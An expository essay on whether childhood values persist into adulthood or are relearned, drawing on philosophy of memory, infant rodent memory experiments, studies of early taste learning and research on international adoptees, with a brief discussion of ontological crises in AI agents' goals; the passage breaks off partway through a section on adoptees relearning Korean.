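# Did the value last, or was it learned again? Telling persistence from relearning in evidence from child development

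## The question, and what persistence and relearning mean

Many adults care about things they cared about as small children, though they no longer think about those things as a child does. Either the value lasted while their thinking about it changed, or they lost it and learned it again as adults. These two histories are hard to tell apart because both can lead to the same adult value. Attempts to distinguish them draw on developmental psychology, the study of memory and, more recently, research on artificial intelligence.

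Imagine a girl, Nora, who at five picks earthworms off the pavement after rain and carries them to the grass. She thinks each worm is a little person who is lost, wants to go home and will be sad if nobody helps. At thirty-five she still rescues worms, even when she is late for work and wearing good shoes. But she now understands a worm as an animal that breathes through its skin and has a nerve cord, no real home and probably no wishes. Her care for worms is a value at both ages, meaning a lasting disposition to favour or protect something for its own sake, which shows in what she chooses, how much trouble she takes and what she feels. She has kept this value even though her concept of a worm has changed completely.

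Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, gave the standard account of such changes in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985). A child who learns that worms eat dead leaves adds a fact to a concept she already has. Conceptual change replaces the concepts themselves. On Carey's account, young children explain animals much as they explain people, by their wants and feelings, and do not group plants with animals. By about ten, they have the beginnings of a biology, in which plants and animals belong together because both have bodies that must keep working for them to stay alive. The word "alive" now means something different to these children, and they have trouble even stating some of what they believed when they were younger.

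### Goals that outlive their terms

At five, Nora cares about lost somebodies, and she counts worms among them. Once she stops believing that a worm is a somebody, it is unclear what her care should attach to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called a similar problem in artificial intelligence an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains, and the agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of that world a number for how good it is. An agent whose model uses classical physics might aim to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. The goal is then undefined, and the agent cannot plan until it has some way to define the goal in terms of the new model.

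De Blanc tried to solve this by translating the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The utility function U assigns numbers only to the states of O₀. Given a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, the agent can score a new state by finding its old counterpart and looking up that state's number, so the translated goal is U applied after φ. To find φ, he searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible when predicting what the agent's actions would do and what it would then sense. In his test, the agent starts with a model of a corridor with four places and the goal of being at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five places. The best result of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal was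 still to be at the right-hand end. He called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

The corridor resembles Nora's case on a small scale, because an agent could also end up at the right-hand end by learning its goal again. De Blanc also considered agents whose goals refer only to a reward signal, and found them unsatisfactory as a design. Such an agent doesn't need to translate its goal. If it lost everything it had learned to want, it could collect its reward at the right-hand end again and soon be standing there as before. An observer who looked once before the change and once after it could not tell whether the agent had translated its goal or relearned it. De Blanc remarked that humans and other animals rely partly on this kind of reinforcement.

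His paper ends by asking how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. A short reference entry on *ontological crisis* on the web forum LessWrong gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences. The example is doubtful because removing the gods from a world of gods, people and inert matter still leaves the people and matter, and with them most of what the believer cared about. A harder test would be to have preferences over a world of particles and fields, which hardly anyone tries. People who learn physics still plan their day in terms of persons, chairs and pains, and think in terms of particles for special purposes. Writers on AI were already raising this doubt in 2012. It is a serious doubt because, if people mostly keep using the old picture, their example shows little about how to carry a value out of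 it.

In 2022, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, returned to the human case as a source of hope. They argued that theorists were trying to invent from nothing a mind whose values survive a change of ontology, when billions of such minds already exist. A woman who loves her dog still loves it after learning that dogs are made of cells and cells of atoms. Her genes contain no description of that dog, so she must have learned to care about it. Learned values can therefore survive large changes in the learner's picture of the world, and there must be a mechanism that one could study and perhaps copy. One suggestion is that no mind has a single ontology to begin with. A small child already knows her mother as a face, a voice, a smell and somebody in the next room, so her attachment spans several descriptions well before anyone tells her about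 cells.

That suggestion is a conjecture, offered without developmental data. The argument also has a gap, because the word "survive" assumes that the love lasted. We know only that the child cared about dogs and that the adult does too. We would see the same thing if the child's love had lapsed and the adult had learned it again through the same family and the same soft heart. In that case, the evidence would show what repeatedly leads people to love dogs, and somebody training an AI system would draw a different lesson from it.

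### Four histories of one value

Nora can have any of four childhoods and still end up on the same wet pavement.

Suppose that her caring at five left a lasting state in her, and that when biology replaced her idea of worms as lost somebodies, her care transferred to the worm as biology describes it. She had no later lesson in caring and needed none. This is persistence, meaning that the adult value exists because she stored the earlier one and kept it through the conceptual change.

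Or suppose that Nora's care would have faded on its own in a few years, but every autumn her grandmother tells her to watch out for the worms. The reminder is too weak to teach the value to a child who never had it. A cousin who hears it just as often still steps on worms. But it is enough to maintain the value Nora already has. This kind of maintenance needs both the stored value and the reminders, and it becomes more like persistence as the reminders become rarer.

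In another version, Nora's care does lapse. At eleven she finds worms disgusting and walks over them with the other girls. At sixteen, knowing some biology, she comes to care about them again, but this is relearning because the value she acquires is new. The same influence may have won her over at both five and sixteen, such as a father who gardens and praises worms at dinner, or an inborn softness towards anything small and helpless. The two values then have a common source, which could be genes, innate drives, family or culture. Relearning from a common source is the most serious rival to persistence, since it also predicts that the same people will hold the same values at both ages, although nothing passes from the earlier value to the later one. She could also relearn the value from a new source, such as a lecturer, but then the match with childhood would be a coincidence, which can't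 explain a pattern that holds across many people.

Perhaps, though, Nora never lost her childhood concept of a somebody. She may use the scientific concept in her biology exam and still use the childhood one when she stoops on the pavement. Psychologists have evidence that adults keep some childhood concepts alongside the scientific ones. When that happens, a value attached to the old concept can stay attached to it, so it doesn't have to be carried over to the new concept or relearned. The conceptual change is then less complete than it looked.

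A real life may well mix these cases, which differ in what would have happened under other circumstances. Without the grandmother, the maintained value would have been lost. If Nora had been sent at six to a household that despises worms, a stored value might have survived, but a value that needed teaching twice would have lost its second teacher. If she had never come to care at five, the gardener would still have won her over at sixteen.

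### Martin and Deutscher's condition

Philosophers of memory drew the distinction long before anyone applied it to values. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set it out in "Remembering" (1966). According to Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, the dominant theory of the following decades came from that paper. Martin and Deutscher gave three conditions for a present thought of a past event to be a memory of it, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009) reproduce in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. The person must represent the event, within certain limits of accuracy. She must have observed it, or experienced it if it was something private like an itch. And her experience must have been "operative in producing a state or successive states" in her, the memory trace, which must finally be operative in producing the representation.

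Two puzzle cases show what the third condition is for. Michaelian and Robins describe Roger, who goes to a magic show, loses his memory in an accident and later makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail. He is imagining, since the show had no part in producing his story. In a harder version, Roger told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane tells it back to him afterwards. The show did cause Roger's present account, by way of Lane, but Roger has relearned what happened and does not remember it. This is why Martin and Deutscher required the causal chain to run through a trace. Roger could still be remembering with any amount of prompting from Lane, provided that a state the show left in Roger also helped produce his account.

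The condition also applies fairly well to values. Nora's value has persisted if her caring at five left a state in her that helps cause her to stoop. This settles some awkward cases. Suppose that at five she passes the value on to her small brother, then loses interest herself, and picks the habit up again from him at sixteen. She would not have the later value without the early one, but she has still relearned it, as in Lane's case. So showing that the early value caused the later one is not enough to show that it persisted.

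Not every lasting effect of childhood counts as persistence. In another variant, a hypnotist at the show leaves Roger so suggestible that he accepts whatever Lane tells him about it. His suggestibility is a lasting effect of the show, but it carries no information about what happened there. Nora's counterpart would be a girl who lost her disgust at slime by handling worms at five. At twenty, she is won over by a lecturer who fails to persuade her squeamish friends. She would learn to care faster than they do. Psychologists call such an advantage savings and take it as a sign of a stored trace, but in this case she stored a tolerance for slime rather than the value.

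An operative cause, in Martin and Deutscher's sense, need be neither necessary nor sufficient for its result. It can produce the result even if something else would have produced it at the same time, and this matters more for values than it did for memory. If the gardener who would have taught Nora her value at sixteen finds her already convinced, she has not relearned it. Evidence of a common source is therefore not evidence against persistence, but it does remove the support that the likeness between child and adult seemed to give.

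Where the trace is located matters less than one might expect. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. With the box they do remember, and they do so as people do, without consulting it. A student who burns chemistry formulae into his palm and reads them by touch in the examination has kept the whole chain inside his body, yet he remembers only what he inscribed. A family might play the role of the box for Nora. That seems to depend on whether the family supplies the entire value each time, as Lane supplied the show, or is part of how she holds a value that is already hers.

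The fit is worst for content. Several causal theorists allow a memory to lose detail but not to gain any. For example, someone may forget that the present was a bicycle and remember only that there was a present. Under that rule, no value could persist through conceptual change, because the child's original care included nothing about the nerve cord. Michaelian and Robins report that each of them has defended a looser rule, which permits new content as long as some of the old content survives. The persistence of a value requires such a rule. It is unclear how much of the old content must survive, and Sutton and Windhorst make the same complaint about the "limits of accuracy" in the original analysis.

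### Doing without the trace

Some philosophers now reject the trace requirement altogether. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, defends the simulation theory, on which remembering is imagining a past event by a reliable process. The same mental system imagines future events and past events that never happened. It cannot draw on experience of those events, so Michaelian infers that it need not do so when the event really happened, although it may. Other critics argue from how memories are stored. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, describes their argument that because many past experiences can shape a single trace, the trace seems unable to tie a memory to any one of them.

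This second criticism matters little for values. Persistence requires a state that dates from before the conceptual change, but the state behind Nora's care can come from experiences with two hundred worms rather than one. The criticism is a problem only if experiences from before and after the change have blended in one state, in which case the value has partly persisted and partly been relearned.

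The simulation theory poses a more serious challenge. A Nora with no stored value might still regenerate it whenever she needed it, out of her temperament and general knowledge, and a simulation theorist might see no reason to consider this worse than having stored it. But Michaelian still distinguishes this from relearning, using a test he calls internality, under which a person relearns when her representation depends entirely on an external prompt. If we apply his test to values, Nora relearns when her father teaches her a second time, but not when her inborn softness renews her care from within. Both cases are relearning by Martin and Deutscher's test, because neither depends on anything the earlier value left behind. Their test is better for the question about childhood values, because the point is to find out whether what the child acquired had any later effect.

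The simulation theory also has trouble explaining forgetting. People forget all the time, and the loss of memory traces would explain why. According to *Remembering the Personal Past*, if simulation theorists readmit traces to explain forgetting, they have no clear answer to how often genuine remembering happens without traces.

We may not be able to avoid the dispute by saying that a value is just a disposition, which people retain without storing anything. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl doubts that the parallel account of memory, on which remembering is retaining an ability, can stand alone. A person who reads an old diary entry may really remember the day or merely repeat what the entry says. To explain the difference, we have to suppose that something besides the entry grounds her ability to represent the event, and that something looks very like a trace.

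### Why likeness does not settle the matter

Michaelian and Robins point out that remembering and relearning might produce exactly similar representations, and that only when and how a person acquired them can distinguish the two. The same is true of values. The adult's care may match the child's in its object, its strength and the walk to the grass, but all four histories predict that match. A match is some evidence of persistence only if it includes a detail that no teacher or temperament would supply twice, such as Nora putting every worm under the third rose bush at five and again, in another garden, at thirty-five.

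Asking her is not much help. Martin and Deutscher described a painter who paints a scene from his own past without realising that it comes from there, so a memory trace can influence someone who is unaware of it. Conversely, the relearners Michaelian discusses believe they are remembering. A woman may therefore be mistaken whether she says that she has always loved worms or that she came to love them at university.

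Researchers compare values across ages in two ways. A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages at one time, while a longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly as they grow older. If a third of five-year-olds and a third of adults rescue worms, a cross-sectional study cannot show that any one person kept the habit. A longitudinal study can show that the children who cared most about worms became the adults who care most. But the result would be the same if those children had gardeners for fathers, who taught them to care at five and again at sixteen, so it cannot alone distinguish persistence from relearning.

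## Forgotten fears in infant rats: reminders against new learning

An experimenter can control what an infant rat learns and whether it is taught the same thing again later. Nobody can control this for Nora, whose father may still be praising worms when she is sixteen. The clearest evidence separating persistence from relearning therefore comes from laboratory animals, and it concerns fears rather than values.

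The experiments make use of how quickly young animals forget. Human adults remember almost nothing of their first years, which psychologists call infantile amnesia, and rats have it too. *Infantile amnesia* (Li, Callaghan and Richardson, 2014) reviews the evidence, including a 1962 experiment in which Campbell and Campbell taught rats between 18 and 100 days old to avoid an unpleasant place. Straight after training, rats of every age avoided it equally well. The youngest had forgotten a good deal after one week and everything after three, while the adults still avoided it perfectly after six weeks. Young rats also forget lessons that involve no fear. Campbell, Jaynes and Misanin (1968), in *Retention of A Light-dark Discrimination in Rats of Different Ages*, trained young and adult rats to the same standard on a food-rewarded task, and the young ones retained less.

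### Thirty shocks, then one a week

Campbell and Jaynes (1966), in *Reinstatement*, gave newly weaned rats 30 shocks on the black side of a box, then one shock a week for the next three weeks. A month after the initial training, they tested whether the rats feared the black side. They compared these rats with some that had only the training and others that had only the weekly shocks. As Galluccio and Rovee-Collier (2006) recount in *Nonuniform effects of reinstatement within the time window*, only the rats that had both showed fear at the test.

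A rat can receive the training, the weekly shocks, both, or neither. For each case, the table gives the predictions of three explanations: the fear persists unaided, the weekly shocks maintain it, or the rat learns it again from the shocks.

| | One shock a week | No weekly shocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained** | Unaided persistence: fear. Maintenance: fear. Relearning: fear. *Result: fear* | Unaided persistence: fear. Maintenance: no fear. Relearning: no fear. *Result: no fear* |
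| **Not trained** | Unaided persistence: no fear. Maintenance: no fear. Relearning: fear. *Result: no fear* | All three: no fear. *No such group* |

All three explanations predict fear in the rats that had both the training and the reminders, so their fear doesn't help us choose among them. The same is true of Nora at thirty-five. The rats that had only the training lost their fear, which counts against unaided persistence but doesn't help us choose between maintenance and relearning, because both predict that loss.

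Only the comparison with untrained rats given weekly shocks can distinguish maintenance from relearning. These rats received everything that could have retaught the trained rats their fear, at the same ages and in the same amount, but they did not learn it. Three shocks were therefore too weak to teach the fear from nothing, and the trained rats' fear must have depended on something left by the first 30. Shock is a common source here because it acted both early and late. The experimenters could remove its early influence and keep the later one, which a longitudinal study of families cannot do.

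The missing group would have shown whether rats fear black places anyway. But an inborn fear should also have appeared in the untrained rats that got weekly shocks, and it did not.

This design does not rule out a mixture of old and new learning. Each weekly shock may have taught the rats a little, not enough to show by itself, and this may have added to what remained of the training. Even then, the fear would still have depended on the earlier training. Campbell and Jaynes called the procedure reinstatement and defined it as "periodic partial repetition of an experience" that maintains the experience's effects, and their experiment demonstrates such maintenance.

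Some infant fears last without reminders. Li, Callaghan and Richardson describe rats that learned in infancy to fear a noise paired with a shock. Rats raised normally had lost the fear ten days later, but those repeatedly separated from their mothers still had it after thirty days, when they were young adults. So whether the fear lasts without reminders depends on how the rats were raised, and a finding that one kind of early learning needs reminders may not hold for another.

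### Reminders that contain no lesson

In 1976, Spear and Parsons showed that a single reminder could bring back a forgotten fear. They paired a light with a footshock for 16-day-old rats. Four weeks later, the rats had largely stopped fearing the light. Other rats with the same training received one shock the day before the test and feared the light strongly. Untrained rats that received the same shock did not.

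This reminder was a shock without the light, so it could not have taught the rats anything about the light. Lane supplied Roger's whole account of the magic show. The shock is more like telling Roger that he looked terrified that evening and then having him describe the show himself. Drugs can also act as reminders. Li, Callaghan and Richardson cite experiments in which the hormone epinephrine, given before the test, reduced infantile forgetting. Epinephrine may return a rat to its bodily state during training, but it contains no information about what to fear.

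Bryant-Brown (1992), in *The Effect of Varying Levels of Reinstatement On Preschoolers' Memory For Location*, explains that Campbell and Jaynes meant their weekly shocks to prevent forgetting, whereas Spear and Parsons used a shock to undo it. The terms for the two procedures later became interchangeable, and she points out that forgetting is a matter of degree, so one reminder could do both. But the difference matters for Nora. Suppose she cares about worms at five and has no interest in them at eleven, and a single wet morning at sixteen brings the care back. If the same morning has no effect on a cousin who never cared, Nora may still have had the value at eleven and only failed to use it, even though its return looks like relearning.

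Bryant-Brown's own experiment shows how hard it is to choose a reminder. She taught preschoolers where 16 objects were, gave a reminder of half of them three weeks later, and tested the children a week after that. A partial cue and a practice test both helped, but studying the locations again helped most. That reminder is also the least useful for detecting a memory trace, because it would teach the locations to a child who had never seen them.

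Human infants respond to reminders much as rats do. Carolyn Rovee-Collier and her colleagues tied a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking made the mobile move. *Reactivation of infant memory* reports that three-month-olds who had learned this normally forgot it completely within eight days. If they briefly saw the moving mobile again the day before the test, they showed no forgetting after two or even four weeks. Bryant-Brown reports that in this line of work, untrained babies who got the same reminder kicked no more than they would have without it. After a single reminder, the revived memory faded at the same rate as the original one.

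Repeated reminders can make a memory last much longer. Hartshorn (2003), in *Reinstatement maintains a memory in human infants for 1½ years*, taught six-month-olds to press a lever that moved a miniature train. Babies of that age usually remember this for two weeks. These babies were given brief reminders at 7, 8, 9, 12 and 18 months, and they still remembered at two years. Untrained children given the same reminders showed no retention at any point. The last reminder came six months before the final test, so by then the children needed prompting only rarely, and their memory was closer to persisting unaided than the monthly reminders at the start suggest.

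These children had also learned to walk and begun to talk between the first lesson and the last test. Their memory lasted through those changes, though a lever that moves a train is presumably much the same thing to a two-year-old as to a baby. In a study of 68 three-month-olds, Galluccio and Rovee-Collier found that a reminder's effect depends on when it comes between learning and forgetting.

### Savings

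A reminder shows that something has survived by bringing the old behaviour back, but even when the behaviour does not return, savings, or faster relearning, can show that something has survived. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, published the method in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again. If the first learning took T₁ and the second took T₂, the savings were (T₁ − T₂)/T₁. He saved about a third of the original time after a day and about a fifth after a month, although he could not have recited the lists before relearning them.

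Ebbinghaus compared his relearning with his own earlier learning, which would be misleading for someone who grew up in between. Suppose a girl needs 40 attempts to learn something at five and 20 to relearn it at twenty-five. If other twenty-five-year-olds learn it for the first time in 20 attempts, she has gained only an adult's ability to learn. Savings suggest a stored trace when she relearns faster than a first-time learner of the same age. This is the comparison that matters when researchers look for savings in adoptees who have lost a birth language or in artificial neural networks.

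In *Effect of Duration of Reinstatement on Retention of A Visual Discrimination Learned in Infancy*, Campbell and Jaynes (1969) trained 160 young rats to tell light from dark, then gave them weekly reminders for ten weeks, each lasting from zero minutes to an hour. One of their tests was relearning the task, and rats given longer reminders did better on it. This fits the view that reminders maintain the original learning, but longer sessions also give more practice, so it fits new learning as well.

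Li, Callaghan and Richardson describe a biological form of savings that Li and Richardson found in 2013. An adult rat needs its NMDA receptors, molecules that help to change the connections between nerve cells, to learn a fear for the first time. A rat that has had the same lesson before can learn it again without them. This gave the experimenters a sign of earlier learning that did not depend on how quickly the rats relearned. They taught 17-day-old rats that a noise came with a shock. Two weeks later, the rats showed little freezing, a sign of fear, when they heard the noise. When the experimenters repeated the training two or seven weeks after the original lesson, the rats learned without using NMDA receptors. They therefore learned as previously trained rats do, even though they had shown little fear before the second training.

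Other infant rats had heard the noise and felt the shocks at separate times, and they still needed the receptors later. So to do without the receptors, rats had to have learned in infancy that the noise came with the shock, not just experienced both.

The switch also fails in adult rats that lost a fear because experimenters disrupted the memory with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making proteins. These rats needed the receptors again when they relearned the fear. Li, Callaghan and Richardson take this to mean that the drug had erased or permanently altered the memory trace. If they are right, the receptor test can distinguish an animal with a dormant memory from one that has to start again. We would like to be able to make the same distinction in a sixteen-year-old.

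There is still some doubt about what these rats stored. *Early life experiences selectively mature learning and memory abilities* links early learning to how the ability to learn develops. Perhaps a rat that has once learned to connect a noise with a shock becomes better at learning such connections in general, and keeps no record of that particular noise. It would then resemble the Nora who got used to slime at five and was easy to win over at twenty. Researchers could test this by training infant rats with one sound and retraining them later with a very different one. If the receptors were unnecessary for learning the new sound too, the savings would be evidence of a better learner rather than of a stored fear.

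### Looking for the trace itself

Other researchers have looked for traces of forgotten fears in the brain. According to Li, Callaghan and Richardson, Kim and colleagues (2012) paired a noise with a shock for rats aged 16 and 23 days. Both groups were equally afraid immediately afterwards. Two days later, the older rats still froze at the noise and the younger ones mostly did not. But both groups had similar levels of an activated enzyme, pMAPK, in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Levels were different in rats of the same age that had received the noise and the shocks separately, so the enzyme seemed to reflect what the animals had learned.

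Children can show a similar mismatch between what they recognise and how their bodies respond. Newcombe and her colleagues showed children photographs of their former preschool classmates mixed with those of strangers. The classmates' faces produced a similar change in skin conductance in children who recognised them and children who didn't, a response that asking the children what they remembered would have missed.

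Travaglia and colleagues (2016) obtained better evidence that the content of an infant memory survives. They shocked infant rats in a particular chamber, and the rats soon seemed to forget. Reminders later in life, including shocks somewhere else, brought back a lasting memory specific to the original chamber, which general nervousness would not explain. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a further control. Just before the first shocks, the researchers gave some rats a chemical that blocked the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps to form memories. Later reminders had no effect on these rats. This control is in one way better than an untrained group, because the rats had received the same early shocks and differed in whether they could store a memory of them.

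The result also holds for a memory that doesn't involve fear. *Mechanisms of critical period in the hippocampus underlie object location learning and memory in infant rats* describes rats that, at 17 days old, learned an object's location. They forgot it quickly, and a later reminder brought the memory back.

The most direct method uses no outside reminder. Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery of “Lost” Infant Memories in Mice*, marked the hippocampal cells that were active when infant mice learned to fear a place, so they could later switch those cells on with light. The mice forgot the place, as infants do. When the researchers stimulated the marked cells in adulthood, the mice showed the fear again, up to three months after training. Cristina Alberini, a memory researcher who took no part in the work, told The Scientist, in *Forgotten Memories Brought Back in Mice*, that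 early experiences "leave very long-lasting traces even if the memories are not expressed".

A 2023 study, *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, included a control to check whether stimulating these cells would frighten any mouse. The researchers placed two groups of infant mice in the same box and marked the active cells of both, but gave shocks to only one group. When the mice were adults, light on the marked cells made the shocked mice freeze but not the others, although both groups had the same number of marked cells. Both groups received the same light, so the difference must have come from what the cells had stored.

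Still, a stored memory that only a laser can bring out plays no part in the animal's ordinary life. If Nora has a dormant care for worms and a new one that she learned at university, and only the new one makes her stoop, then by Martin and Deutscher's test her value is relearned, even though she never lost the old one.

Researchers now mostly accept that infant memories can survive, and recent work examines why animals fail to use them. *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting to persistent memory* (2026) treats infantile amnesia as a failure of retrieval and links its end to the development of another brain region, the retrosplenial cortex. According to *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood* (2025), the adult brain also stores experiences in a form suited to retrieval by a meaningful reminder, so needing a cue is not peculiar to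 infants, though they may need a stronger one.

A recovered memory may differ from the original. *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila* (2026) reports that a reminder can restore a forgotten aversion to a smell in fruit flies. By the time of the reminder, the trace had gone from the circuit that drives the flies' behaviour, and the paper proposes that the memory had moved to circuits that do not drive behaviour but help with later recovery. The paper also reports false memories created from forgotten information. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists studies reporting that, in mammals, the growth of new nerve cells in the hippocampus can turn a precise memory into a general one. A revived response therefore shows that old material contributed to it, but one has to check separately how much of the original content remains.

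### From fears to values

A successful reminder is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a reminder revives a fear in trained animals but does nothing in untrained ones, some of the original memory survived. If it revives nothing, the memory may be gone, or the reminder may have been the wrong one. Li, Callaghan and Richardson suggest that forgetting has two stages, in which a memory first becomes hard to reach and later decays altogether. A marker such as pMAPK could in principle show which stage an animal has reached, but Kim and colleagues looked for it only two days after training, and nobody then knew how long it would last. We have no such marker for a person who has stopped caring about something. A convincing case of relearning would require showing that an early value left no trace, and that is therefore much harder than showing that it left one.

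A conditioned fear is also much simpler than a value, and could be little more than a stored prediction. The rat avoids the black side because it expects to be hurt there, whereas Nora gains nothing by rescuing worms. The revived memory of an object's location involves no pain, but it isn't a value either, because the rat need not care where the object is.

The greatest difference from Nora's case is that these rats never have to give up the concepts in which they learned their fear, whereas Nora no longer believes in the lost little persons she set out to help. The rats' brains grow a great deal between infancy and adulthood, but the dark compartment looks the same to them and a shock there still hurts. A fear can lie dormant and return when its object looks the same as before.

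## Early tastes and birth languages after the source is withdrawn

Some children lose the source of an early lesson for reasons unrelated to research. For example, a baby may stop drinking formula and never have it again, or a Dutch family may adopt a Korean baby, and nobody around her speaks Korean after that.

Losing the source of an early taste or birth language is a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers make the change. It helps distinguish persistence from relearning because a child needs something to relearn from. But some of the source may remain, and it may maintain what the child first learned or let her learn it again. Withdrawal also leaves any inborn leanings in place.

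### Vanilla in the ketchup

Manufacturers often flavoured infant formula with vanillin, the main flavour compound in vanilla, so that babies would take it more readily. For *The Influence of Early Experience with Vanillin on Food Preference Later in Life* (1999), Haller and colleagues gave German teenagers and adults ketchup with and without vanillin. Those who had drunk formula as babies tended to prefer the ketchup with vanillin, while those who had been breast-fed tended to prefer it plain.

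Ketchup was a good choice because hardly anyone has eaten it flavored with vanilla, whereas a liking for vanilla ice cream could come from years of eating it.

Food companies add vanilla to many products, however, so both the formula-fed and the breast-fed children encountered it later in foods such as puddings and biscuits. This later exposure can explain the difference between the groups only if the formula-fed children ate more vanilla, or if it affected only people who already had some liking for the flavour. The second possibility is maintenance, and the ketchup test cannot distinguish it from persistence without reminders.

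No one assigned the babies to bottle or breast, either. Mothers who chose formula may later have bought more sweet food, so their children could have learned the liking twice, first from formula and again from food at home. The breast-fed group may also have had some exposure, because flavours from a mother's diet reach her milk. *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* describes an experiment by Julie Mennella and Gary Beauchamp of the Monell Chemical Senses Center, in which babies fed for 25% longer and drank 20% more when breast milk tasted of vanilla.

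An experiment on mice had the controls that the German study lacked. In *The olfactory critical period is determined by activity-dependent Sema7A/PlxnC1 signaling within glomeruli*, researchers exposed newborn mice to vanillin on days two to four after birth. At six weeks, these mice responded more to vanillin than unexposed mice did, and were still interested when they met it again. They showed no such change towards eugenol, which smells of cloves. Mice exposed on days nine to eleven showed no effect, although their exposure was more recent. So a few days of exposure to vanillin at the right age can have a specific and lasting effect on mice. The experiment doesn't show whether the same happened to the people in the German study, or whether the mice liked the smell or merely noticed it.

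### Formula that tastes bad

Some babies drink hydrolysed formula, whose proteins are broken into small pieces to make an allergic reaction less likely. It tastes bitter and sour. Little in an older child's diet tastes like it, so exposure to the taste ends much more completely than exposure to vanilla does.

Inborn taste also counts against the rival explanation here. According to Beauchamp (2011), babies are born liking sweet things and disliking bitter ones, although experience can modify these reactions. Inborn preferences might lead someone to like vanilla at two different ages, but they should make people dislike hydrolysed formula at any age.

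Mennella's group randomly assigned babies to ordinary or hydrolysed formula, and varied when they started it and for how long they drank it. *You Are What You (First) Eat* reports a sensitive period before four months of age, when exposure to a flavour determined how pleasant the baby found it. Because the formula was assigned at random, the parents' own tastes cannot explain the result. In an earlier randomised trial, mothers drank carrot juice either late in pregnancy or in the first months of breast-feeding, and their babies accepted carrots more readily at six months.

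*Obesogenic Programming Effects during Lactation* reviews two randomised trials that gave babies both a flavour they knew from their mothers' milk and a new one. The babies accepted more of the familiar flavour but not of the new one, so they had learned that particular flavour rather than become less fussy in general. The researchers tested them within months, while they were still babies, so the trials show that babies learn tastes very early but not how long those tastes last.

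Results from later ages are harder to interpret. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that children who had drunk bitter hydrolysed formula as babies preferred sour juices at four or five. The effect did not extend to all bitter foods, since infants fed vegetable hydrolysates showed no particular preference for broccoli. Outside experiments, children also drink hydrolysed formula because of a known or suspected allergy, and their families may go on feeding them differently.

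The best evidence comes from a German trial that randomly assigned babies at high risk of allergy to one of four formulas, three of them hydrolysed. *The German Infant Nutritional Intervention Study (GINI)* reports that some of the children took a taste test at ten, and those who had drunk any of the hydrolysed formulas in infancy were more willing to accept the most bitter one, a casein hydrolysate. By then they had gone most of a decade with almost no exposure to these formulas, and random assignment had determined who received them. However, only a subgroup took the test, and children who developed allergies may have stayed on special formula for longer than the trial required.

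Accepting a bitter drink is also different from liking it. A ten-year-old who minds the taste less than others do may have kept a tolerance rather than a preference, like the girl who got used to slime. The German adults came closer to showing a preference because they chose the vanilla ketchup over the plain, but they had been eating vanilla all along.

### A language that nobody around them speaks

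Adoption abroad removes a source more abruptly than weaning does. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) write in *Early development of abstract language knowledge* that adopted children who could already speak their birth language usually begin to forget words within months and, as adults, report no memory of it.

Studies of adoptees are relevant here because the adoptees' exposure to their birth language stopped on a known date, and people who have never heard that language make a natural comparison group. A language is not a value, though, because people can know Korean without caring about anything in particular.

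The first prominent study, *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (Pallier and colleagues, 2003), found no trace of the birth language in adults whom French families had adopted from Korea as children. The adoptees remembered no more Korean than French people who had never heard it, and brain scans showed no special response to Korean sentences. The researchers proposed that such children lose their first language entirely, and that this loss resets the brain's language network so that it can take up the second language as a native speaker's would. Hyltenstam and colleagues later challenged the claim of total loss.

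Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, used a different test and found a trace of the birth language. Chinese uses the pitch of a syllable to distinguish words, and French does not. The researchers scanned the brains of 48 girls aged between nine and 17 in Montreal, according to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*. Some had grown up speaking only French, some spoke both Chinese and French, and some had been adopted from China at about 13 months on average and had heard only French since. When the girls compared Chinese tones, the adoptees' brains responded like those of the Chinese speakers, although the adoptees no longer understood any Chinese. Girls who had only ever known French showed a different pattern.

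These results conflict less than they seem to. Adoptees lose the words of their birth language within months, and a listener who doesn't know the words gets little from a whole sentence. Babies start to learn the sound distinctions of their language in the first year, and adoptees may keep these after they have lost the words.

In *Evidence for Preserved Phonetic Sensitivity to Lexical Tones in Chinese International Adoptees*, Chang, Perrachione and Lim found that nine adult adoptees identified pitch patterns better than English speakers but worse than Mandarin speakers. To test for hidden knowledge of words, the researchers played the Mandarin words for "high" and "low" in high and low voices and asked only about the voice. Mandarin speakers answered more slowly when the word contradicted the voice. The same adoptees showed no reliable delay, which suggests that the words meant nothing to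 them.

### Thirteen sessions of Korean

Neither study tested for savings, meaning whether the adoptees could learn their birth language faster than other people. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017) tested this in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, comparing 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea as children with 29 other Dutch adults of similar age and education. About half of the comparison group were siblings or partners of Korean adoptees.

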